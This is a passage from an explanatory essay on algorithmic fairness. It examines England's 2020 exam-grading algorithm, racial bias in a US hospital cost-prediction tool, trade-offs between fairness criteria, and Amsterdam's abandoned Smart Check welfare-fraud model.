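Scotland had used a similar method and released its results on 4 August, with 124,564 of them lowered by one grade. After a week of protest, its exam authority gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. England's education secretary responded that day by promising pupils an appeal based on a mock exam. English A-level results came out on 13 August as planned.

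On 17 August Ofqual announced that every pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade. GCSE pupils got their results on the same basis on 20 August. So England didn't discard the algorithm completely, because pupils kept the about 16,000 A-level grades that were higher under the model.

Ofqual's chair told MPs that it had been a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would ever accept the algorithm, as FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco* records. Boris Johnson, the prime minister at the time, told the Covid inquiry in October 2025 that the algorithm hadn't worked, the BBC reported. According to EdCentral, a senior civil servant told the inquiry that the Department for Education knew by July 2020 that grades would be unfair to pupils whose teaching the pandemic had disrupted. These statements are strong evidence that ministers and officials mishandled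 the policy, but they don't show that the teachers' judgements that replaced the algorithm were fairer.

### What the teachers' grades changed

Since nobody could end up below their teacher's grade, at least 13.9% of A-level grades were now A*, nearly twice the share in 2019. The share at A or better rose by more than 12 percentage points, after falling by one point between 2018 and 2019. Two-thirds of A-level students had at least one result upgraded. Ofqual's researchers later found that teachers' grades at GCSE and A level averaged about half a grade higher than results in earlier years, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021).

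Teachers had made generous predictions before 2020. When Ofqual looked back at GCSE English in 2011, it found that teachers had expected 77% of pupils to get at least a C, but only 65% did. That grade mattered a great deal to pupils and also counted in official measures of schools' performance.

Lee and colleagues found that the teachers' generosity changed the gaps between groups only slightly. The clearest change at A level was that boys no longer did slightly better than girls with the same GCSE results and background, as they had in earlier years. Lee and colleagues think this reflects real attainment, partly because they saw no such change at GCSE. But the change appeared in both the teachers' grades and the model's, and both depended on teachers' rankings, so comparing them can't rule out that teachers ranked girls more favourably than exams would have.

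Research from before the pandemic suggests that teachers over-predict grades more for some ethnic minority groups and for disadvantaged pupils in general, but less for disadvantaged pupils with high attainment. If Leah came from a poor family, her teachers might therefore have predicted her grades more cautiously than those of an equally good pupil from a richer family. When comparing school types, Lee and colleagues found one group whose grades may have been disproportionately high. It covered about 6,300 GCSE entries from pupils with weak earlier results, most of them at independent schools, and the same was true of their grades under the model.

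### Who paid for the higher grades

Raising everyone's grades can cause harm because pupils use them to compete for university places. Ofqual had warned that university admissions rely on grades staying fairly stable from year to year. Universities make many offers conditional on particular grades, so a sudden rise leaves them with more successful applicants than they planned for. They then have to find extra room, ask some people to wait a year, or take fewer applicants who don't hold an offer.

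People who took their exams in other years also lost out. People with 2019 A levels who applied to university later had to compete with applicants who had been graded far more generously. Later pupils could do the same work as someone from 2020 and get a lower grade, because results eventually came back down. By August 2026, GCSE results matched pre-pandemic outcomes (Boomer-Clark, 2026, *Why 2026 GCSE results matching pre-pandemic outcomes is impressive*).

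Pupils with strict teachers lost ground to pupils in the same year whose teachers were more generous. Suppose two schools have equally good pupils and the same past results. One school predicts how its pupils would do on a good day and gives 40% of them an A. The other gives 25% an A, which is what exams would probably have produced. The model would have given about 25% at both schools an A. Under the final rule, the generous school keeps its 40% and the strict one gets 25%. Ofqual had said that preventing this was the main purpose of the model, and the teachers' submissions showed that schools did differ in how optimistic they were.

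### Whether a school's past should decide a pupil's grade

The model kept an A worth about the same across schools and from year to year, but only by limiting the grades any one pupil could get. Teachers could recognise an exceptional pupil, but nobody could check that an A meant the same thing in different schools. Exams usually provide both comparable grades and recognition of individual achievement, at least roughly, because everybody answers the same questions. So arithmetic didn't force a choice between them, as it did with COMPAS.

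Many critics objected in principle to using other people's results to grade a pupil, especially a high achiever at a school with a weak record, even apart from any inaccuracy in the model. On this view, Leah has a complaint even if the model is right about most pupils and treats every ethnic and income group alike, because she worked for her grade and missed it because of earlier pupils' results.

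Ofqual's defenders can answer that statistics shape grades in a normal year too, because exam boards use predictions about the national cohort when they set grade boundaries. Ordinary marking is also unreliable. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* (2026) reports research suggesting that thousands of pupils would have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. Ofqual compared its model with ordinary marking and found them about equally likely to produce the right grade. The teachers' grades didn't directly measure pupils' work either, since they were forecasts of results in an exam that never happened.

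These are good replies to the charge of inaccuracy, but they don't fully answer Leah's complaint. A national grade boundary applies to all pupils equally, and a pupil who writes an outstanding paper can still clear it. Marking errors can affect anyone. The model's errors fell predictably on pupils who were much better than their school's record, and nothing those pupils had done in class could raise the limit on their school's top grades. That is a strong reason not to treat such a model's grade for an individual as final, but a weaker reason to accept every teacher's grade, because a regulator could instead have kept the model and reviewed the work of pupils like Leah before results day.

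The appeals the government offered would have come after results day and required a valid mock result. Pupils could also sit a real exam in the autumn. This would have judged Leah on her own paper, but too late for a university place that September.

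## American hospitals: the case for choosing a definition before training

Ofqual knew that its grading model favoured small classes and accepted this. In American hospitals, much more widely used software favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients, apparently without its manufacturer noticing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to an early decision about what the software should predict.

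### A tool that predicted spending

The software selected patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues studied its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

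At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

Race was not one of the software's inputs. The gap arose because the software was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care over the following year. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the difference, such as trouble getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate Black patients, on average, as healthier than they are.

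Testing the scores against spending would have shown that they were well calibrated, but spending was the wrong target. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way but with different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

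| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The study's best-known figure is a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5% of automatically selected patients, if the bias were removed. No retrained model achieved this increase, which comes from a simulation that used illnesses visible only in hindsight to replace healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it.

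The doctors who made many of the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the same number of patients by predicted illness. The doctors were responding to the scores, so these figures don't show whom they would have chosen without the algorithm.

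### What changed after 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

The case also influenced government guidance. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) note in *Fair-Enough AI* that the White House's non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used it as an example of discrimination. They also cite a federal regulation that bars many health providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. Neither the Blueprint nor the regulation shows how many hospitals have changed their targets.

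Researchers have since looked for ways to identify a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method on health care claims and found that about 1,000 patient records were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examined the hospital case to see whether the choice of inputs matters too. According to Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) in *Designing equitable algorithms*, when cost is the only available target, leaving out past spending and demographic details can make the scores a better guide to medical need.

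Counting chronic illnesses has its own weakness, because the count relies partly on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues examined this using a national survey that tested participants' blood for diabetes. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes risk for every racial group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

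### What training for accuracy chooses by default

Even if the manufacturer had chosen a perfect target for the model to predict, it would still have faced the conflict between fairness criteria. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved that training a model only for accuracy by default favours calibration over equal error rates.

Calibration follows from the way training penalises mistakes. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group a score of 0.3, but half of them turn out to need care. A common penalty is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), which here averages 0.29. Raising the score to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.25, so training will push the score up, provided the model's inputs distinguish this group from others. The saving of 0.04 is the square of the original miscalibration, 0.2. A model whose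 penalty is close to the lowest possible therefore can't be badly miscalibrated. For this penalty, Liu and colleagues prove that:

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess penalty)

The excess penalty is the model's average penalty minus that of the best possible score, which also uses group membership. If the excess is 0.0001, the average calibration gap is at most 4 percentage points. In experiments on two real datasets, including the one from Broward County, models were fairly close to calibrated even when group membership was not an input.

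Training for accuracy does nothing similar for error rates. Suppose every patient has either a 60% or a 20% chance of needing extra care, and a hospital offers a place to everyone with the higher score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 60% | 75 | 25 |
| Patients with a score of 20% | 25 | 75 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% |
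| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |

Every score in this example is correct, but half the people in group B who need the programme miss out, compared with a tenth in group A. Liu and colleagues show that improving a model's accuracy doesn't generally remove such differences when base rates differ. A manufacturer that trains for accuracy has therefore chosen calibration, even if it never discusses fairness.

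### Choosing in advance, step by step

Before building a model, an organisation should ask whether it needs to rank people at all. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a lottery or a queue may be better when the available measures barely separate the people who most deserve help from the rest.

If ranking is worthwhile, published procedures can help with the next choices. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, reviews several, including one with six steps by Michelle Seng Ah Lee and co-authors. It begins by defining ethical success and ends by selecting the model that best fits the organisation's values. For a hospital, a full sequence might look like this:

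1. Name the harm. In a care management programme, the main harm is that a sick patient gets no help.
2. Choose a target that tracks this harm, such as chronic illness, and check whether it is equally reliable for every group.
3. Choose the fairness criterion and the acceptable gap. Since the harm is a missed patient, the hospital might require the false negative rates of Black and white patients to be within five percentage points of each other.
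4. Measure the human-only process by the same criterion. Some doctors would choose patients without seeing a score, and the hospital would later count how many sick patients of each race they had missed.
5. Train the model.
6. Set the threshold, taking account of how many places the programme has.
7. Test the model on patients whose records played no part in training.
8. Keep measuring after launch, because patients change and so does the way doctors use the scores.

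The fourth step is easier in a hospital than in a court, because a hospital can keep recording the health of patients it doesn't select. Without this step, nobody can tell whether an eight-point gap is a reason to withdraw the model or an improvement on what doctors do alone.

The order matters because an organisation that chooses its definition of fairness after seeing the results can choose one that its model already meets. But developers rarely know in advance which gaps are achievable. Buijsman describes mathematical methods that map the options and show where fairness can improve only if accuracy falls. A sensible hospital would treat its initial limit on the gap as provisional and explain any later change.

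### Data, training or threshold

Developers can reduce a gap by changing the data, the training or the threshold. In the hospital case, the researchers addressed the cause of the bias by replacing the target in the data, and they left the training method alone. Replacing the target works only if a better measurement exists, which is seldom true of crime.

To change the training, developers add a second penalty to the one for inaccurate predictions:

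total penalty = prediction error + *λ* × gap between groups

Setting *λ* to zero gives the default trade-off, and raising it allows more prediction error in exchange for a smaller gap. This method can handle many criteria. However, choosing *λ* is a moral judgement, even though *λ* is a technical setting, and a gap that is small in the training data may be larger among new patients.

A hospital that buys its software may be able to change only the threshold. Lowering it for one group is simple to do and to reverse, but openly treats people with the same score differently. It can also be expensive. In the example above, cutting group B's false negative rate from 50% to 10% would require offering places to 60 more patients, of whom only 12 would need them.

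Bambauer and Zarsky suggest replacing a single cutoff with graduated responses, a gentler change that applies to everyone. A court could release people with COMPAS scores of 1 to 4, set bail for scores of 5 and 6, order electronic monitoring for 7 and 8, and detain only those with 9 or 10. Many of the people ProPublica counted as false positives would then face something milder than jail, although people who can't pay bail can still be jailed.

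### Searching for an equally accurate model

Developers can sometimes shrink a gap without losing accuracy, because many different models can predict equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and equal numbers of each would repay. Two models each make 100 mistakes, all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. The first wrongly refuses 70 women and 30 men, and the second wrongly refuses 50 of each. Using the second model closes the gap without reducing accuracy. Retraining a model from a different random starting point can be enough to produce such differences, according to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025).

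Models can also reach the same predictions in different ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions for every applicant, even though gender influenced one and the other relied on facts such as income and tax history.

Multiplicity matters in American law because of how disparate impact cases work. A rejected applicant first shows that a lender approves one group less often. The lender can reply that its model serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity.

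Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that past data alone can't prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A flexible enough rule can memorise the right answers for one set of past applicants and approve everyone in another. It would be perfectly accurate on the first set and show no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. A court therefore has to judge whether the alternative is likely to work in future, which requires a standard of reasonableness as well as statistics.

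Finding the *least* discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but finding a less discriminatory one is often feasible. When Laufer and colleagues generated random alternatives using real datasets, some had smaller disparities on new data without performing worse. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes a way for developers to show that further searching is unlikely to bring a meaningful improvement.

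One drawback of multiplicity is that if two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, the loan depends on which model the bank happened to keep. Similarly, a defendant's release in Harris County depended on which magistrate was sitting. Choosing the model with the smaller disparity at least gives the bank a reason for its choice.

### "Fair enough"

Bambauer and Zarsky want developers to make trade-offs deliberately because regulators have mostly avoided making them. In their guidance, officials ask for accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias, but they seldom say which should give way when these conflict. Critics can then attack a system for whichever value it sacrifices. Bambauer and Zarsky cite a medical review that criticised some heart-risk scores for placing too many Black patients in a lower-risk category and others for placing too many in a higher-risk one.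 Both complaints may be right, since a high score can give one patient access to treatment and rule out surgery for another. But a developer can't satisfy both by always moving the scores in the same direction.

Bambauer and Zarsky propose that where the law sets no clear priority, a system is fair enough if its developers weighed the trade-offs carefully and fixed every flaw they could without much loss to other kinds of fairness. They also recommend that developers document their reasons. The hospital tool probably fails this test, because a better target would have helped sick Black patients with little loss elsewhere. Bambauer and Zarsky would apply the same ethics to human systems, and want anyone proposing to ban an algorithm for unfairness to check first that the existing process doesn't have the same fault.

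This is a good answer to critics who expect a system to satisfy every criterion at once, but the standard is lenient. "Almost any conscientious and well-considered decision" would pass, so a company could meet it with a thoughtful memo defending a trade-off that most patients would reject. Documentation helps those patients only if somebody outside the company can read and challenge it.

### When a fixed criterion harms the people it should protect

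Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who include Sharad Goel, argue that a rigid fairness criterion can leave every group worse off. Their main example is diabetes screening, which takes time and money and is typically worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. They estimated risk for about 18,000 people in the national survey and compared three ways of deciding whom to screen:

| Rule | Cutoff for white patients | Cutoff for Asian patients | Result |
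|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff for everyone | 1.5% | 1.5% | Screens 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% | Screens about 85% of each group |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | Misses 0.7% of people with diabetes in each group |

Both equalising rules screen some white patients who would be better off unscreened and skip some Asian patients who would benefit. Hiding race from the model causes similar harm. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening, and about 9% of white patients would get one they didn't need.

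Buijsman gives a similar example from lending. A bank that aims for equal approval rates to help a disadvantaged group can end up offering its members more loans they can't afford, and the resulting defaults leave them poorer.

These examples are a strong argument against adopting an equality rule out of habit. They don't count against choosing a definition in advance, since Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also choose one when they judge screening by its benefit to each patient. Screening is also an unusually easy case because the country could afford to screen everyone who would benefit, so nobody has to lose a place.

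With a fixed budget, somebody does lose. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where rides for Black residents cost more because they live further from the courthouse. Maximising appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally produces 710. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose, the equal split was the most popular option, and only 19% preferred maximising appearances. An organisation should compare options this way before it fixes a criterion, so that it knows who gains and who loses.

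### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers say that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate. Buijsman explains that forcing a model to treat two groups alike can keep it from using real differences between them. The loss of accuracy is sometimes small, as it was when Kleinberg and colleagues required equal release rates in their New York bail simulation.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object that these calculations measure accuracy against a biased record. If arrest records exaggerate racial differences in offending, a fairness constraint could make a model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. Using ProPublica's data, they found that common models worsened the racial bias already in the data, and that correcting this bias need not make predictions of crime less accurate.

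The hospital study supports their reasoning with better evidence. The model trained on illness predicts illness more accurately than the model trained on spending. It seems worse when judged by spending, because its top group accounts for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. The researchers could compare the models on both measures because they had medical records and laboratory results as well as bills.

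Nobody has an equivalent record of crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, so whether a constraint improves predictions of crime depends on an assumption about how biased arrests are. They also describe ProPublica's data as the data used to train COMPAS, although reporters assembled them after the county had scored the defendants. Their finding that models amplify bias is therefore better evidence about similar models than about how COMPAS was built.

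Equalising rates does real harm when the target is accurate, as in diabetes screening, but when the target is biased, some or all of the apparent harm may be a measurement error.

### Who chooses, and what American law allows

The hospital tool's manufacturer chose cost as its target, and patients could hardly object because they did not know about the choice. Cost was a normal target in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, it judged all of them by how well they predicted cost.

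Buijsman would base the choice on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off. An organisation would identify the most vulnerable group and prioritise the fairness measure that affects it most. This gives developers a definite answer, but people who reject Rawls need not accept it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would consult the people affected, although they admit that it is hard to decide who they are. Amsterdam's city government tried to choose a definition in advance for a welfare model.

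American law can penalise an organisation both for a policy that unnecessarily disadvantages one group and for treating people differently by race to fix that. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates would have won promotion. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the exam would have been illegal. The ruling does allow an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. This is a legal reason to choose a definition of fairness before training, when nobody has a result that could be taken away.

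Choosing a new target is probably the safest method legally, because the model still applies the same rule to everyone. Setting separate thresholds by race is the riskiest. Using race as an input would correct the diabetes scores, but Bambauer and Zarsky warn that it carries significant legal risk even when the purpose is fairness. They add that, after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, courts might also strike down government models that developers have adjusted only to equalise results.

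Federal policy has also moved against disparate impact claims. According to Laufer and colleagues, regulators had been telling firms to look for less discriminatory models. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the underlying statutes. The May 2026 version of *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* still describes firms as potentially liable if they fail to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

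### Choosing a definition for doctors

Most of this procedure would work without software. A hospital could tell its doctors that the programme is for the sickest patients, not the most expensive ones, decide how large a racial gap in missed patients it will accept, and then publish the results each year. Arnold and colleagues simulated a version of this idea with release targets for New York's judges.

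However, the hospital can't test a definition on its doctors as easily as on a model. It can run ten models on last year's records and compare the gaps, but it can't ask the same doctors to judge the same patients ten times and forget their earlier answers. It would have to adopt one instruction, wait, and measure what happened. Bambauer and Zarsky also note that human decisions are so scattered that the priorities behind them are hard to see and improve.

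A precise definition also makes the doctors' procedure more like an algorithm. Doctors can apply a rule like "Enrol everyone with at least five chronic illnesses" without a computer, but it is still a score with a threshold. The hospital could easily check whether doctors followed the rule, but doctors could no longer enrol a patient with a single illness that was rapidly getting worse.

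## Amsterdam: a fairness definition chosen in advance, and a return to caseworkers

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a system that gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores for childcare benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

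Amsterdam's city government had been designing its own welfare algorithm, Smart Check, since 2019, and wanted to avoid another such scandal. It followed much of the procedure set out for hospitals in the previous section. Before the model affected any applicant, the city chose a fairness criterion and measured its caseworkers against it. The city also gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as probably the first of its kind.

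### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

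Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. People who are overpaid welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, not catching as many fraudsters as possible.

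### Fifteen features and a threshold of 0.56

The model scored applications using 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. The officials who reviewed flagged families in the childcare scandal had no such information.

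An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The data also differed from ordinary applications, since more than half of the past cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

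This difference can make a sensible-looking threshold far too low. Suppose half the training cases deserved investigation, 7% of ordinary applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data, but the odds among ordinary applications are about 13 times lower, so the chance that such an application deserves investigation is about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

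### Why the city chose equal shares of wrongly flagged people

The city's data scientists had their own guide to choosing a fairness criterion, *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022). It uses a decision tree from the University of Chicago, whose questions include whether a flag brings people help or harm. If a flag does harm, the handbook recommends looking at false positives, which can be compared across groups as a share of everyone in the group, of those flagged, or of those who did nothing wrong.

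Amsterdam chose to measure wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected measuring them as a share of those flagged, which is 100% minus the predictive value, because it considered that measure too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency.

The city's criterion also needs less data, because it uses only the number of people wrongly flagged and the size of the group. The false positive rate requires outcomes for unflagged people as well, so the selective labels problem affects it.

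The same decision tree includes the question of whether the labels can be trusted. According to the handbook, they generally can be for most datasets, but this was an optimistic assumption for Smart Check.

### Both groups could claim to be the one wronged

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
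| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The base rates can be calculated from the middle two rows. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not deserve investigation. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68% divided by 43.88% is about 40%, so about 60% deserved investigation. The same calculation gives a base rate of about 47% for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports does not specify which applications the figures cover, but base rates this high look much more like those of the past investigations used for training than those of ordinary applications.

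The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, and among people who had done nothing wrong, it was much more likely to flag those who were non-Dutch. It also missed about 56% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation, compared with 41% of the non-Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants could object to all three differences, but Dutch applicants could also object, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

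Amsterdam's criterion supports the non-Dutch applicants' complaint, but meeting it would not have resolved that complaint. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had done nothing wrong. The difference would almost vanish among ordinary applicants. If 6% of one group and 5% of the other had done something wrong, for example, wrongly flagging the same share of each group would produce false positive rates within about 1% of each other.

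### What the city found when it tested its caseworkers

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

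The caseworkers' errors followed a different pattern. They wrongly sent women for investigation more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants somewhat less often than Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model at this stage was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the human-only process.

These results do not show that caseworkers were lenient with migrants. Investigators decided which flags counted as wrong, and they can be biased too. Suppose caseworkers flag ten Dutch and ten non-Dutch applicants, and five in each group have done nothing wrong. If an investigator mistakenly finds fault with one of the five innocent non-Dutch applicants, the records show five wrong flags for Dutch applicants and four for non-Dutch ones, so the mistake makes the process look kinder to migrants.

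### How reweighting changed the model

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else.

The usual version of this technique chooses weights that give both groups the same base rate. In a hypothetical set of 200 past cases, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants deserved investigation:

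| | Number of cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, deserved investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, nationality no longer helps predict who deserves investigation, so the model gains less from features that merely indicate nationality, which might include a pattern of recent addresses.

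On the test data, the share of people wrongly flagged was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, regarded this as permission to continue.

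However, the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model that was fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical because the groups become too small to measure.

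### What the arithmetic does and does not rule out

The reweighting also made the predictive values less equal, though this was not mathematically guaranteed. The theorem from the Broward County section rules out equality on every criterion at once, but it does not rule out making every gap smaller. Lighthouse Reports makes a common overstatement when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

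Suppose a better model wrongly flagged 16.0% of all non-Dutch applicants instead of 17.7%, and correctly flagged 26.0% of all Dutch applicants instead of 20.9%, with everything else unchanged. It would make fewer mistakes about both groups, and every gap would shrink:

| Gap between the two groups, in percentage points | Original model | Hypothetical better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 11.7 |
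| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.9 |
| Wrong among those flagged | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 3.9 |

The city's preferred criterion is compatible with equal predictive value. If the model flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about 35% of the people it flagged in each, it would wrongly flag 14% of each group. Three of the four published measures would then be equal despite the different base rates, but the error rates would have to differ. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model would flag 35% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch applicants.

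The wider gap in predictive value resulted from how this model responded to this reweighting, and a different correction or better data might have avoided it. The theorem does not rule out a model without the wider gap, though no one has shown that Amsterdam could have built one from its records.

### The 2023 pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

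The pilot also failed on effectiveness. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while a flagged application was about as likely to deserve investigation as one flagged by caseworkers. At the same likelihood, more investigations mean more people investigated needlessly. The City of Amsterdam's own summary is more favorable, stating that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives. But that summary gives no figures, while Lighthouse Reports based its account on results the city supplied.

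A threshold set too low probably explains most of the extra flags, and the city could easily have fixed this by raising it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced the groups in a set of past investigations, but that didn't guarantee the same balance among new applicants.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The real numbers could be more or less conclusive, but this example shows why the city could call its bias analysis inconclusive after 1,600 applications.

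The pilot also had no human comparison group. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Pulitzer Center reports instead that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to the Algorithm Register, an employee checked each application that the model flagged, which may explain the discrepancy. These checks provide a safeguard for applicants, but they do not show whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

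Women and Dutch applicants, the groups that did worse in the pilot, had also done worse under caseworkers. Without caseworkers screening a random half of the applications, nobody can tell whether Smart Check reduced or increased that bias, or whether both patterns came from how investigators judged the cases.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had required that the model not unintentionally discriminate, and could not say with certainty that the model met this requirement. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024. By then the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

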